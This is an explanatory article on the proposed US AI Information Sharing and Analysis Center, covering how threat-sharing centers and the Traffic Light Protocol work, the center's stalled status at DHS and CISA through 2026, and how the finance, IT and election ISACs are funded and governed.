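# The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC)

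## What an information sharing center is and what the 2025 plan proposed

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) is a proposed US body through which companies and public agencies would exchange information about threats to the security of artificial intelligence. The Trump White House proposed it in July 2025, in one sentence of *America's AI Action Plan*, a collection of policy recommendations. The plan gives the lead on the center to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, already exist for banks, electricity companies, water utilities and other industries. Most are private nonprofits whose members warn one another about attacks. The AI-ISAC would apply the name and at least some of the methods of these centers to a technology that all of those industries use.

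### How a warning travels

A criminal group that has written malware, rented a server to control it and composed a convincing email will usually try the same package on many companies, because changing it takes time and money. The first company to notice the attack therefore has evidence that can help the next target if it arrives in time. In *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johnson, Badger and colleagues borrow a phrase from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security to describe the aim, which is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

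Johnson and colleagues illustrate the harm of withholding information with a scenario about an unnamed retailer that relies on its own defenses. Criminals use custom malware to steal millions of card numbers, and nobody notices for several weeks. The credit card companies discover the breach when they trace a wave of fraud back to purchases at the retailer. The retailer tells its customers about the theft but does not share the details of the attack, and in the following weeks attackers use the same methods to breach several other retailers. Because this is a teaching scenario, it cannot show how often sharing would have changed the outcome. Johnson and colleagues claim only that the retailers could have avoided part of the losses.

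Sharing through an ISAC would work roughly as follows. Suppose staff at a bank receive an email with a malicious attachment. The bank's security team analyzes the email and extracts threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack that others can use to detect it. These include the sender's address, the address of the server that the malware contacts, and the attachment's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies any exact copy. The team submits the indicators to the center, either under the bank's name or anonymously.

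Analysts at the center check anonymous reports for details that would identify the victim. At a forum that FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, runs for central banks and regulators, the submitter alone is responsible for removing such details, but staff also review every report. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report, but Johnson and colleagues point out that readers may trust a warning less when they cannot tell where it came from. Two anonymous reports of the same attack may also come from a single source, in which case neither corroborates the other.

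The analysts also add context. A defender given only an internet address may not know whether to block it, watch it or look for it in last month's logs, so the center attaches notes on where the indicator came from, how to use it and what it relates to. Reports collected over time can also reveal links between attacks. In another of the handbook's scenarios, analysts from several companies compare malware samples from a few years of attacks and find enough in common to suspect that one coordinated campaign was behind events that had looked random. Members can do some of this work for each other, as when one company posts a sample it received and another with a better laboratory works out how the attacker's servers operate and reports back to everyone. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the center turns members' submissions into regular alerts and analytical reports.

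Before the alert goes out, it needs a marking that limits how far recipients may share it. The common system is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The current version, from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2022), has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

| Label | How far a recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | To nobody else; at a meeting, it stays with the people present |
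| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's own organization, to those who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Also to the organization's clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | To peers and partners in the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone |

The sender chooses the label and may add further restrictions, and anyone who wants to share the information more widely must ask the sender first. During an investigation, for example, a center may ask members not to visit a suspect website, because a visit could alert the attacker, and relax the label later. These rules have no legal force, according to *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that deals with cyber defense. The system depends on trust, and a member who leaks can expect to receive less information next time. In the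 White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), the government committed to respecting the labels on information that companies volunteer, except where they conflict with law or policy. FIRST says the labels do not affect freedom of information laws, which matters more for a center run by a government department than for a private one.

Suppose the bank's alert goes out as GREEN. In urgent cases, the center can send the indicators in a standard machine-readable format, so that another member's firewall blocks the attacker's server before anyone reads the alert. Members also search their old logs in case the attack has already reached them. If a member finds a new variant of the attack or a mistake in the alert, it tells the center, which updates or withdraws the alert. Even companies that ignored the alert benefit a little, because the attacker has fewer routes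 left once others have closed theirs.

Information sharing has limits. Many organizations only receive indicators and never contribute any, and a warning doesn't help a company that lacks the staff or tools to act on it. Attackers can also switch to another server once they see that defenders have blocked one, although Johnson and colleagues count the expense of switching as a benefit of sharing.

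### Where the centers came from

The ISAC model dates to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed on May 22, 1998. The directive concerned critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as energy and finance, which US security policy divides into sectors. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the government then asked each sector to set up its own organization for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the first formed in 1999. MITRE (2017), a nonprofit research organization that works for the government, lists financial services, information technology, electricity and water as the first sectors to do so. The National Council of ISACs, which the centers use to coordinate with each other and with government, began in 2003 and had 28 member organizations in 2026.

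The government had a practical reason to ask industry to do this. Private companies own and operate most of the country's critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*, so the first traces of an attack usually appear on networks that no federal agency can see.

The ISACs that came out of the directive are fairly uniform in their basics. An ISAC is normally a private nonprofit that serves one sector. The owners and operators of that sector's infrastructure join voluntarily, pay fees and govern the center themselves. Most, but not all, ISACs keep a warning desk open around the clock, some set a threat level for their sector, and most deal with physical as well as digital threats. Funding has also varied. The Center for Internet Security, which operated the center for state and local governments and its elections counterpart, described them in its *Election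 Security Spotlight* as the only ISACs then receiving annual money from Congress. It also wrote there that ISACs are, by design, not federal organizations.

The National Council adds that many ISACs have delivered useful information to their members faster than government partners did. The Council represents the centers and gives no figures, so its claim deserves some caution. But if the claim is even roughly right, it counts against the proposal's choice to put a government department in the lead.

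### What the Action Plan asked for

In its 2025 plan, the White House recommended an AI-ISAC through which the critical infrastructure sectors would exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead the center in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The recommendation is one sentence in the plan's part on infrastructure, under a heading on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

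DHS is a natural choice if the users are power companies and hospitals, because CISA already runs information sharing programs with infrastructure operators. The proposal doesn't specify which part of DHS would do the work, though. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The plan also has it lead evaluations of the most capable models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that build them (frontier developers), so it would bring contacts and technical knowledge that DHS may lack. The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that coordinates cyber policy among agencies.

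The plan's phrase "led by DHS" could describe two very different institutions. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, took it to mean in its July 2025 report on the plan that DHS would both create the center and run it, which is a reasonable reading. But the plan uses "led by" throughout to show which agency should carry out a recommendation, as when it calls for new technical standards for data centers "led by" the Defense Department and others. Read that way, DHS might only set up the center and then hand it to a nonprofit of the usual kind.

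The plan's wording suggests that owners of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, would be at least as important as members of the center as frontier AI developers. The paragraph that introduces the recommendation is about these owners, many of them short of money, who can use AI to defend themselves but take on new risks when they do. Its examples of those risks are data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err. The paragraph hardly mentions AI developers, who have a separate recommendation in the part of the plan on innovation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, shows that the White House wanted the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help leading American developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other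 security risks. That recommendation did not include a sharing center. But when Cybersecurity Dive later reported on the preparations, it described a center for the AI industry, in which AI companies would exchange information and brief the government.

The plan also made several related recommendations. DHS would issue guidance to companies on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. Federal agencies would share AI vulnerabilities they already knew about with the private sector, using existing channels for cyber vulnerabilities. Under a separate heading on incident response, the plan recommended that NIST, including CAISI, work with industry so that standards and equipment for emergency response teams would account for AI. CISA would revise its incident response playbooks to require an agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer. The Defense Department,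 DHS and the Director of National Intelligence would encourage the "responsible sharing" of AI vulnerability information under an executive order of June 2025.

At least two of the plan's recommendations for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities don't mention the AI-ISAC, and one of them points to existing channels. The center may have been meant for news of attacks, with vulnerabilities going through the older channels, but it is equally possible that nobody had yet decided how to divide the work.

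The sentence proposing the center omits most of its design. It includes no budget or deadline. It leaves open whether developers, infrastructure operators or the existing sector centers could join, whether members would have to report attacks, and what obligations the new center would have to the existing ones. It has no provision on legal protection for companies that share information, although a 2015 law is relevant to that question. The White House also did not define an AI-security threat.

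### A center for a technology

Cybersecurity Dive described the proposed center as the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector of infrastructure, and attributed the difference to the government's view that AI security concerns every sector. For example, an electricity company and a hospital share little equipment, but both may depend on the same developer's AI model. If someone finds a way to manipulate that model, both are exposed, and the electricity and health centers would each see only part of the problem. The information technology center comes closest to covering this gap because it serves the software industry, but it is also limited to one sector.

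An AI-ISAC would lack an advantage of centers that serve a single industry. Johnson and colleagues say that sharing within an industry succeeds because its members tend to run the same kinds of systems and face attackers who use the same methods. A bank can guess what another bank will do with a warning. Members of an AI center might have nothing in common except that they build or use AI, which could soon be true of nearly every large organization in the country. The markings that limit how widely an alert can be shared would also be harder to apply. Recipients may share a GREEN alert within their "community", which FIRST takes to mean the whole cybersecurity and defense community unless someone defines it otherwise. A developer with a sensitive report would probably want to share it with a smaller group.

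### Three meanings of "AI threat"

How tight the circle should be depends on what the center handles, and the phrase "AI threat" covers at least three different things.

An AI security threat can be an attack that uses AI, such as phishing emails written by a model or malware that chooses its own next step. Anyone can be the victim, and much of the evidence is familiar. A malicious server's address, for example, is worth blocking whether a person or a model wrote the email that led to it. Existing ISACs can already circulate such indicators, but they mostly lack information from AI developers. The company whose model the attacker used may have records of the account and its owner's requests, perhaps from before the first email was sent.

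Attacks on AI systems or their developers are a different problem. Some are intrusions, meaning unauthorized entry into a computer system, in which the attacker tries to steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Other attacks exploit weaknesses in the model itself, called model vulnerabilities. Poisoned training data can create such a weakness, and a jailbreak exploits one with an input that makes the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model, at scale and against the competitor's terms, to copy that model's abilities. An intrusion leaves indicators much like those in the bank's report. A jailbreak is less like the bank's case, because the attacker can reword the input and the lasting remedy may be a change to the model that only its developer can make.

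Cybersecurity Dive's examples of information the center might help circulate cover both attacks that use AI (sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware) and vulnerabilities in AI models.

Finally, the threat may be a flaw that AI has found in ordinary software. For instance, a model might read an operating system's code and discover a mistake that would let an intruder in. Nobody has attacked anything yet, and the model has worked as it should. The software's maker needs to write a fix, and users need to install it, before an attacker finds the same mistake. In its 2025 plan, the White House predicted that AI's growing skill at coding would help both cyber offense and defense, but it made no recommendation about such flaws in the passage on critical infrastructure. In June 2026 the government assigned them to the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a separate body led by the Treasury. These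 flaws need nearly the opposite handling from the bank's alert about a malicious address, which should reach as many defenders as possible at once, because early news of an unfixed flaw is as useful to an attacker as to anyone else.

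## How far the DHS plan has got

DHS does not appear to have opened the AI-ISAC. Public reporting up to early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the White House proposed the center, shows no launch, charter, budget or request for comment, and no decision to drop the idea. In the last known official statement, on February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said the government was still weighing several options.

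A private organization announced its own "AI-ISAC" at Kennedy Space Center in Florida in October 2025. It is separate from the DHS center, which Andersen still described as undecided four months later. It is unconfirmed whether the private organization has active members or has circulated any warnings.

### Andersen's account

Andersen spoke at a summit of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, and took questions from reporters afterwards. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him describing the plan as "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through", with "a couple of different options" to consider. He knew of no timeline. Cybersecurity Dive called the document a draft implementation memo and said several agencies were reviewing it.

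The government calls a document "pre-decisional" when it comes before a decision and commits nobody to anything. Agencies can often withhold such documents from freedom of information requests, which may be one reason the options have not become public. Six months after the Action Plan, officials had a draft on how to carry out its one sentence about the center. That was slow, but the plan had set no deadline. Nextgov/FCW wrote that the White House had "ordered" the center, but the plan only recommended it.

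Andersen told reporters that the most important part was to find "the right balance in the approach between government and industry leadership". The Action Plan had called for the center to be "led by DHS". If everyone in government had taken this to mean that DHS would run the center, there would have been little to balance, so at least one of the options probably gave companies a real share in running it. But Andersen did not describe any of the options, and he could have meant something weaker, such as an industry advisory board for a center that DHS controls.

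He also talked about duplication, but the three trade-press accounts of the event differ on who might duplicate whose work. Nextgov/FCW reported that the government did not want to set up something too similar to what private companies might already have. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* similarly describes a wish to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's efforts instead of coordinating with them. Cybersecurity Dive reported nearly the reverse, that the government wanted to get its own center right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

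Andersen may well have said both things, since he spoke on stage and again to reporters, but they lead to different designs. If good private channels already exist, DHS could support one of them or just connect them. If the danger is that companies will walk away from a government center, DHS has to build one they prefer to anything they could set up themselves. None of the three accounts reports Andersen naming the private efforts he had in mind, so it is hard to tell how much of the job he thought they already did.

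He only hinted at who the members would be. He said the administration was committed to "supporting this industry" and to fostering information sharing, which fits a center for AI companies better than one for water utilities and hospitals. But he was addressing technology companies and may have chosen his words to suit them. The reports include no comment from him on the center's budget, on legal protection for members, or on whether it would handle model vulnerabilities as well as intrusions.

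### After February

Later that month Andersen, who had described the memo in public, became acting director of CISA, the part of DHS most likely to carry it out. No further public statement about the center seems to have followed. By July 2026, CyberScoop's page collecting its stories on the AI-ISAC held two entries, one on the Action Plan and one on the February summit. This is weak evidence, because editors can forget to tag stories, but it is consistent with the absence of news elsewhere. Public sources don't show whether the memo stalled in another department, CISA put it aside, or the work is continuing in private.

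During this silence about the AI-ISAC, DHS moved ahead with another information sharing project. In 2025 the department had disbanded the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework set up in 2006 for consultation between government and infrastructure companies. At the February summit Andersen also discussed its replacement, which he said would explicitly address cybersecurity and allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables. He had no timeline for that project either. At the end of June, CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that the new council, ANCHOR-CI, was coming. It would let intelligence agencies work with the owners of water, power, internet and telecommunications systems on cyberattacks and vulnerabilities. The council could presumably host a working group on AI, although the reports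 on it do not mention one.

Meanwhile, the White House gave related work to other bodies. Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security led to the Treasury's clearinghouse. In July, the White House said that it would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October, the White House set up a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure organizations and others. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, Geller wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). None of these steps formally replaced the AI-ISAC, but each covered some of the coordination that it might have done.

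Which agency should lead on AI security also remained an open question outside government. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats to it. The AI-ISAC would then be less unusual, because it would serve a recognized sector like most other ISACs. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted in Johnson (2026), *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war. Such a fight seems likely over the AI-ISAC memo, since several agencies have to approve it and one of them would lead the center, but there is no direct evidence that a fight delayed the memo.

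### What CISA has to work with

CISA is the obvious part of DHS to build the center, but it has shrunk considerably since the start of 2025. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites 3,732 full-time employees from fiscal 2025 documents and reports a loss of around 1,000, or 27 percent. Most other accounts put the loss at a third of the workforce, which would be over 1,200. *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026) puts it at "more than 1,000", which narrows the gap.

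The people who left CISA included many key experts in areas such as AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency's chief AI officer left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by late May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

The administration has proposed further cuts to CISA. Its fiscal 2026 budget would have reduced the agency's funding by 17 percent and its staff by 1,083. For fiscal 2027 it proposed cutting as much as $707 million and 766 full-time posts, by Axios' count. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, put the possible layoffs from a cut of about the same size at 900. These are requests to Congress, which sets the budget, so they should not be added to the staff already lost. They do show that the White House, which wants DHS to lead a new center, has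 also wanted CISA, the part of DHS most likely to take on that role, to do its existing work with less money and fewer staff.

CISA has begun to hire again. Andersen planned to hire about 300 people, and in September 2026 roughly 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). If all of them join, they will replace about a quarter of the staff CISA lost. Andersen said that operational teams and regional staff had priority. Some of the new employees could be useful to a sharing center, but he did not describe the hiring as preparation for one.

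CISA was also late in getting access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos was among the AI systems that most worried the government, and in the spring of 2026 officials were preparing for attackers to use models like it. Axios reported that other agencies received initial access to Mythos and CISA did not. Part of the AI-ISAC's job would be to warn hospitals and power companies about what new models let attackers do, and an agency can write those warnings much better if it can test the models itself instead of learning about them from others.

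An industry source told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that the agency's employees no longer seemed to have the authority to work with industry as they once had. The source is anonymous and represents at most one part of the industry. But the complaint matters for the AI-ISAC, because companies would send few reports to a center where they knew no one, however good its technology.

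Axios notes that some experts doubted how effective CISA was at securing infrastructure even before the staffing cuts. If they were right, new staff alone would not fix the problem. There is also no thorough public account yet of the cuts' effects. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study them. In their letter, which Greig describes in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026), the lawmakers acknowledge that little is known about how the agency has replaced the knowledge it lost.

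The White House has kept CISA involved in some AI security work. The June executive order made it one of three agencies jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that calls the agency "in tatters". The order also directed CISA to help write guidance on defending federal networks with AI. Andersen told a conference that month that the agency would help the Treasury set up the clearinghouse. The order gave CISA more to do than it had in May, when an industry source described it to Axios as "at the table, not in the game".

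### CISA's own priorities

In the same June speech, Andersen divided the government's AI security work into several "buckets", Cybersecurity Dive reported. They included helping AI developers secure their models, using AI to defend networks, and helping businesses and state governments govern AI. He said CISA would be involved in all of them. An AI-ISAC could help with at least the first, but he did not list a sharing center among the tasks.

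Andersen has described his job as deciding what CISA can leave undone. He has said the agency should protect the .gov domain and civilian federal systems, and coordinate the security of critical infrastructure nationally. In June, CyberScoop reported, he argued for admitting openly that some systems matter less than others. This approach is sensible for an agency with a third fewer people, but it makes progress difficult for a new project that came without funding.

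The agency's fullest statement of its plans is *CISA 2030*, a ten-page strategy published on October 26, 2026. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) lists the strategy's objectives under its three headings, "defend", "harden" and "prevail", and the AI-ISAC is not among them. Several objectives are broad enough to cover it, including integrating state, local and industry cyber defense, coordinating intelligence for critical infrastructure, and assessing and developing emerging technologies. According to Starks, the document largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles, so it was unlikely to announce a new institution, but a center close to opening would have been an easy example to give under any of those objectives.

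The strategy requires CISA to begin a review of its core services within 60 days of publication, by December 25, 2026. CISA then has 180 days to put the results into practice, and it will report on progress after a year. The review would be a natural time for the agency to say whether it still intends to build the AI-ISAC. In November Andersen followed the strategy with an internal memo, described in Geller (2026), *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. A sharing center would fit under "partnerships", but so would most of CISA's work with companies.

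### A nominee and a defense bill

Andersen may not be making these decisions for much longer. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office in January 2025. The first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months of waiting. On November 9, 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analysis company Palantir.

At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised senators an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) quotes him comparing CISA to the 911 emergency line and saying he wants to give defenders better tools, including AI. He did not commit to a larger budget, but said he would ask for more money if the analysis showed a need. These promises are general, and he could keep them through an AI-ISAC or some other way of working with industry.

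His confirmation is uncertain. At the hearing he denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021, and two senators, the Democrat Ron Wyden and the Republican Thom Tillis, then planned to place holds on his nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold is a senator's notice of objection, which makes a quick vote difficult. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. An acting director can also sign a memo, but may have a harder time than a confirmed one winning an argument with the Treasury or the Commerce Department over who leads on AI.

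Congress could create the center by law, but no enacted law is known to do so or to fund it. The most likely vehicle in late 2026 is the annual defense bill, to which lawmakers often attach cybersecurity measures. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have been lobbying for a different addition to the bill, a renewal of the 2015 sharing law. A stopgap measure extends that law's protections only until December 11. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that the industries want an extension through 2035.

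DHS may not need a new law to begin setting up the AI-ISAC. It began replacing its disbanded advisory council on its own initiative, and it could probably convene AI companies the same way. But analysts and a 24-hour warning desk need funding every year, and if DHS is to provide it, Congress has to approve the money.

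## How the finance, IT and election centers work

The existing centers have different sources of funding. FS-ISAC, the center for finance, charges thousands of firms fees based on their size. IT-ISAC, the center for information technology, is funded by dues from a much smaller group of companies. The Elections Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC) was free to election offices because CISA paid for it, until CISA stopped in 2025. The centers also differ in who can join, who chooses the board and how much access government officials have to shared information.

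### Finance

FS-ISAC began in 1999, and the nonprofit that runs it today dates from 2003, according to its tax filing for 2024, which Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc* reproduces. For tax purposes it is a business league, the same category as a chamber of commerce. It is headquartered in Reston, Virginia, has three offices in Europe and one in the Asia-Pacific region, and reported 113 employees.

More than 5,000 organizations belong to FS-ISAC, the finance center. It puts the combined assets of its member firms at $100 trillion, spread over more than 75 countries. Only regulated financial firms and their trade associations can be full members. Security vendors and the companies that manage banks' networks take part under separate agreements, and vendors cannot use the system that carries the alerts. A US community bank or credit union with assets under $1 billion can choose a minimal membership that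 provides only the alerts critical to the whole sector.

The center sorts its members into nine tiers by size and assets. Larger firms pay higher dues, and a firm's tier also determines how many of its staff can use the alert system. Only firms in the top five tiers can vote for the board, which has 15 voting directors, though smaller firms can win seats on it. Members have no formal say over the board's decisions after the election.

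FS-ISAC took in $50.9 million in 2024. About 98 percent of that was income from services, including dues, and none of it came from grants. The service income averages a little under $10,000 per member. The center also runs conferences and employs staff to look after sponsors, so some of the money must come from conferences and sponsors, and average dues are probably lower.

It took FS-ISAC a long time to reach this size. ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, which collects the center's tax filings, shows revenue of only $4.1 million in 2011, twelve years after the center started. The center spent more than it earned every year from 2018 to 2021, and at the end of 2020 its debts were larger than its assets. It recovered in 2022, partly because of $4.1 million in contributions. At the end of 2024 it held $22.7 million in payments for services it had not yet delivered, presumably largely members' prepaid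 dues. These advance payments give the managers some time to react if members start to leave.

Members report what has happened to them or to a supplier they depend on. The operating rules suggest reporting phishing emails, attempted account takeovers, break-ins, stolen card data, vulnerabilities that are not yet public and lessons from past incidents. News freely available online counts as a submission only if the member can connect it to an event at its own firm. Software checks the indicators in a report against earlier reports and commercial databases before an analyst assesses them. Alerts don't identify the reporting firm unless it agrees.

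FS-ISAC, the finance center, holds threat calls twice a month for each of three world regions. In a crisis, its staff can contact members directly and call a special meeting. Its rules set no time limit for sending out an alert. If a member submits a report without a marking, FS-ISAC treats it as AMBER, which means only members and their security contractors can see it. Outsiders rarely learn which alert stopped which attack, so the best public evidence that the center works is that thousands of firms keep paying for it. This evidence is indirect, since a bank might also pay because its peers do.

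Regulators and supervisors cannot use FS-ISAC's channels, except for authorized staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems. A bank can therefore tell other banks about a break-in without the same message going to its supervisor. FS-ISAC has two liaisons at CISA and two with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who bring government reports back to members. A member's information goes to either government only with that member's explicit permission, and without its name.

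The members are competitors, so the center also has antitrust rules. Members may not discuss prices, sales or business plans, or use the center to organize a boycott of a vendor. The board can expel a member that breaks the rules without refunding the rest of its annual fee.

### Information technology

IT-ISAC is also a business league, but a much smaller one. It formed in 2000 and started work in 2001. In 2024 it had revenue of $1.7 million and no employees, according to the tax filing in Siviq's *Information Technology-Information Sharing and Analysis Center Inc*. A management company, Conrad Inc, runs it for $1.26 million a year, nearly three quarters of its spending. Conrad's owner, Scott Algeier, is also IT-ISAC's executive director, which the center disclosed in the filing. FS-ISAC's chief executive earned $1.57 million that year, slightly more than IT-ISAC collected in dues from all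 its members.

IT-ISAC's undated *Membership Brochure* lists three levels of membership: Bronze at $3,000 a year, Silver at $8,000 and Gold at $25,000. A Bronze member can join one of the center's special interest groups, a Silver member three and a Gold member as many as it likes. More importantly, only Gold members have guaranteed seats on the board, which had 39 voting members in 2024. The membership as a whole elects just one director. Any applicant the center accepts can therefore have more influence over IT-ISAC for $25,000 a year than most banks have over FS-ISAC.

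IT-ISAC collected $1.52 million in dues in 2024. At the brochure's prices, that would correspond to about 60 members if all were Gold and about 500 if all were Bronze. The real number should be between the two, unless the center gives large discounts. Apart from dues, the center earned some interest and $132,957 for supplying threat analysis to a separate sharing group run by CompTIA, an IT trade association. None of its revenue came from federal grants. Its directors in 2024 included Mary Ann Davidson and Peder Jungck, whom the brochure identifies as executives of Oracle and BAE Systems.

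IT-ISAC accepts only private organizations as members, although it invites government agencies to webinars and speaking events. Companies based abroad can apply, but the center reviews every application and rejects those from some countries, partly to comply with US regulations. An AI center would probably need similar screening if it handled reports about attacks on American models.

Paying members get thousands of threat indicators a week through a shared platform, including some from DHS, and a daily threat report. They also get more than 250 "playbooks", each describing how a particular attacker works, and a tracker with over 10,000 reports of ransomware incidents. A company that needs help can send a request to the center's staff and to analysts at other member companies. The technical committee meets every week, and most of the special interest groups meet every two weeks. The public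 materials contain no dated case of an IT-ISAC warning that prevented an attack, so it is hard to judge how quickly the center works in an emergency.

IT-ISAC's special interest groups have let it serve people outside its own sector without setting up a new organization each time. The brochure lists six groups, including one for food and agriculture companies and one for voting technology companies. A third is for providers of critical online software, and the other three deal with advanced threats, insider threats and physical security. The makers of voting machines had their own forum within IT-ISAC, closed to everyone outside their industry, while the officials who bought the machines belonged to EI-ISAC.

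None of the six groups is about AI, though the brochure may be out of date. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a response to the 2025 Action Plan, argues that the government does not need to create a new ISAC. It says that AI threats come up often in IT-ISAC's technical committee and interest groups, and that the center has "dedicated forums" for them. The post gives no examples and mostly treats AI as a tool that attackers use, alongside phishing and malware. It does not say how much IT-ISAC does about poisoned training data, stolen model weights or jailbreaks, or whether the frontier developers take part.

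### Elections

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, set up EI-ISAC in 2018 alongside the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which has served state, local, tribal and territorial governments since 2003. EI-ISAC is not a company or an independent association. CIS's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes the MS-ISAC as a division of CIS directed by an executive committee and the members. Both centers were free. Any state or local government body, including schools and public hospitals, could join the MS-ISAC, and EI-ISAC gave election offices additional warnings and training.

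The money came from CISA through a cooperative agreement, a form of federal grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023) gave the recipient the "dominant role" but allowed CISA, among other things, to approve reports and subcontracts, redirect the work and stop an activity that missed its specifications. CISA also promised to seat the center's liaison officers beside its own analysts and to help with security clearances.

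The notice suggests a middle course for an AI-ISAC, in which DHS would pay a nonprofit to do the daily work but would keep a veto itself. The weakness of this arrangement is that funding could end after one year. The agreement in the notice had two one-year budget periods, and the second depended on available funds and on CISA deciding that further support was in the government's interest.

For the first year, from September 2023 to September 2024, the notice made $43.0 million available. This is close to FS-ISAC's entire budget, but the federal money also covered security services for members, such as sensors that watch network traffic, software that blocks malware on individual computers and a service that stops users from connecting to malicious websites. A center that only circulated warnings would need far less money.

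On past election days, EI-ISAC ran an online "situational awareness room" where officials from across the country could report threats as they appeared. In 2024, EI-ISAC warned the cybersecurity director for Maine's secretary of state about harmful websites in time to block them before they could be used to attack the state's election-related systems, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* Nobody can know whether the sites would have done any damage.

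Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC* makes larger claims for the MS-ISAC, reporting that in 2024 it detected more than 40,000 potential attacks and blocked 25 billion connections to malicious sites. It also claims that members received alerts almost twice as fast as from commercial alternatives. CIS had a strong incentive to present its work favorably when its funding was in danger. Blocked connections are also a poor measure of harm avoided, because one infected computer can try to reach the same malicious site thousands of times.

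### How the federal money ended

EI-ISAC lost its funding first. *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) loses federal funding*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), dates the announcement to February 2025. In a March 4 letter to Representative Joseph Morelle, CISA (2025) confirmed that it had ended funding for several of the center's activities because the work "no longer effectuates Department priorities". It had also paused all its election security work during an internal review. The review followed a White House order on free speech and began by examining the agency's earlier efforts against false information.

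The letter did not claim that EI-ISAC's warnings were late, wrong or unused. The cut seems to have come from a political dispute about CISA's role in elections and to have had little to do with the quality of the center's alerts.

CISA told Morelle that CIS could keep managing EI-ISAC with other money. CIS at first declined. Votebeat (2025), a news site that covers elections, reported on March 11 that CIS had posted a notice that it no longer supported the center because the funding had ended. But a reduced version survived, as the 2025 elections showed.

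On March 6, days after the letter, the government also canceled ten categories of the MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis, help with incidents, training and support for new members, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. It kept funding the network sensors, website blocking and security advisories for the time being. CISA told StateScoop, which covers state government technology, that the cuts to the two centers would save about $10 million a year and "eliminate redundancies". CIS decided to pay for the canceled work itself, at about $1 million a month.

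On June 23, 2025, CIS introduced paid membership. Many states had already passed their budgets for the coming year. Single organizations that signed up before September got 18 months for the price of 12. CISA let its agreement with CIS expire at the end of September, and members had to pay from October 1. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported CISA's announcement that it had "transitioned to a new model" for state and local governments, which included grants and free tools.

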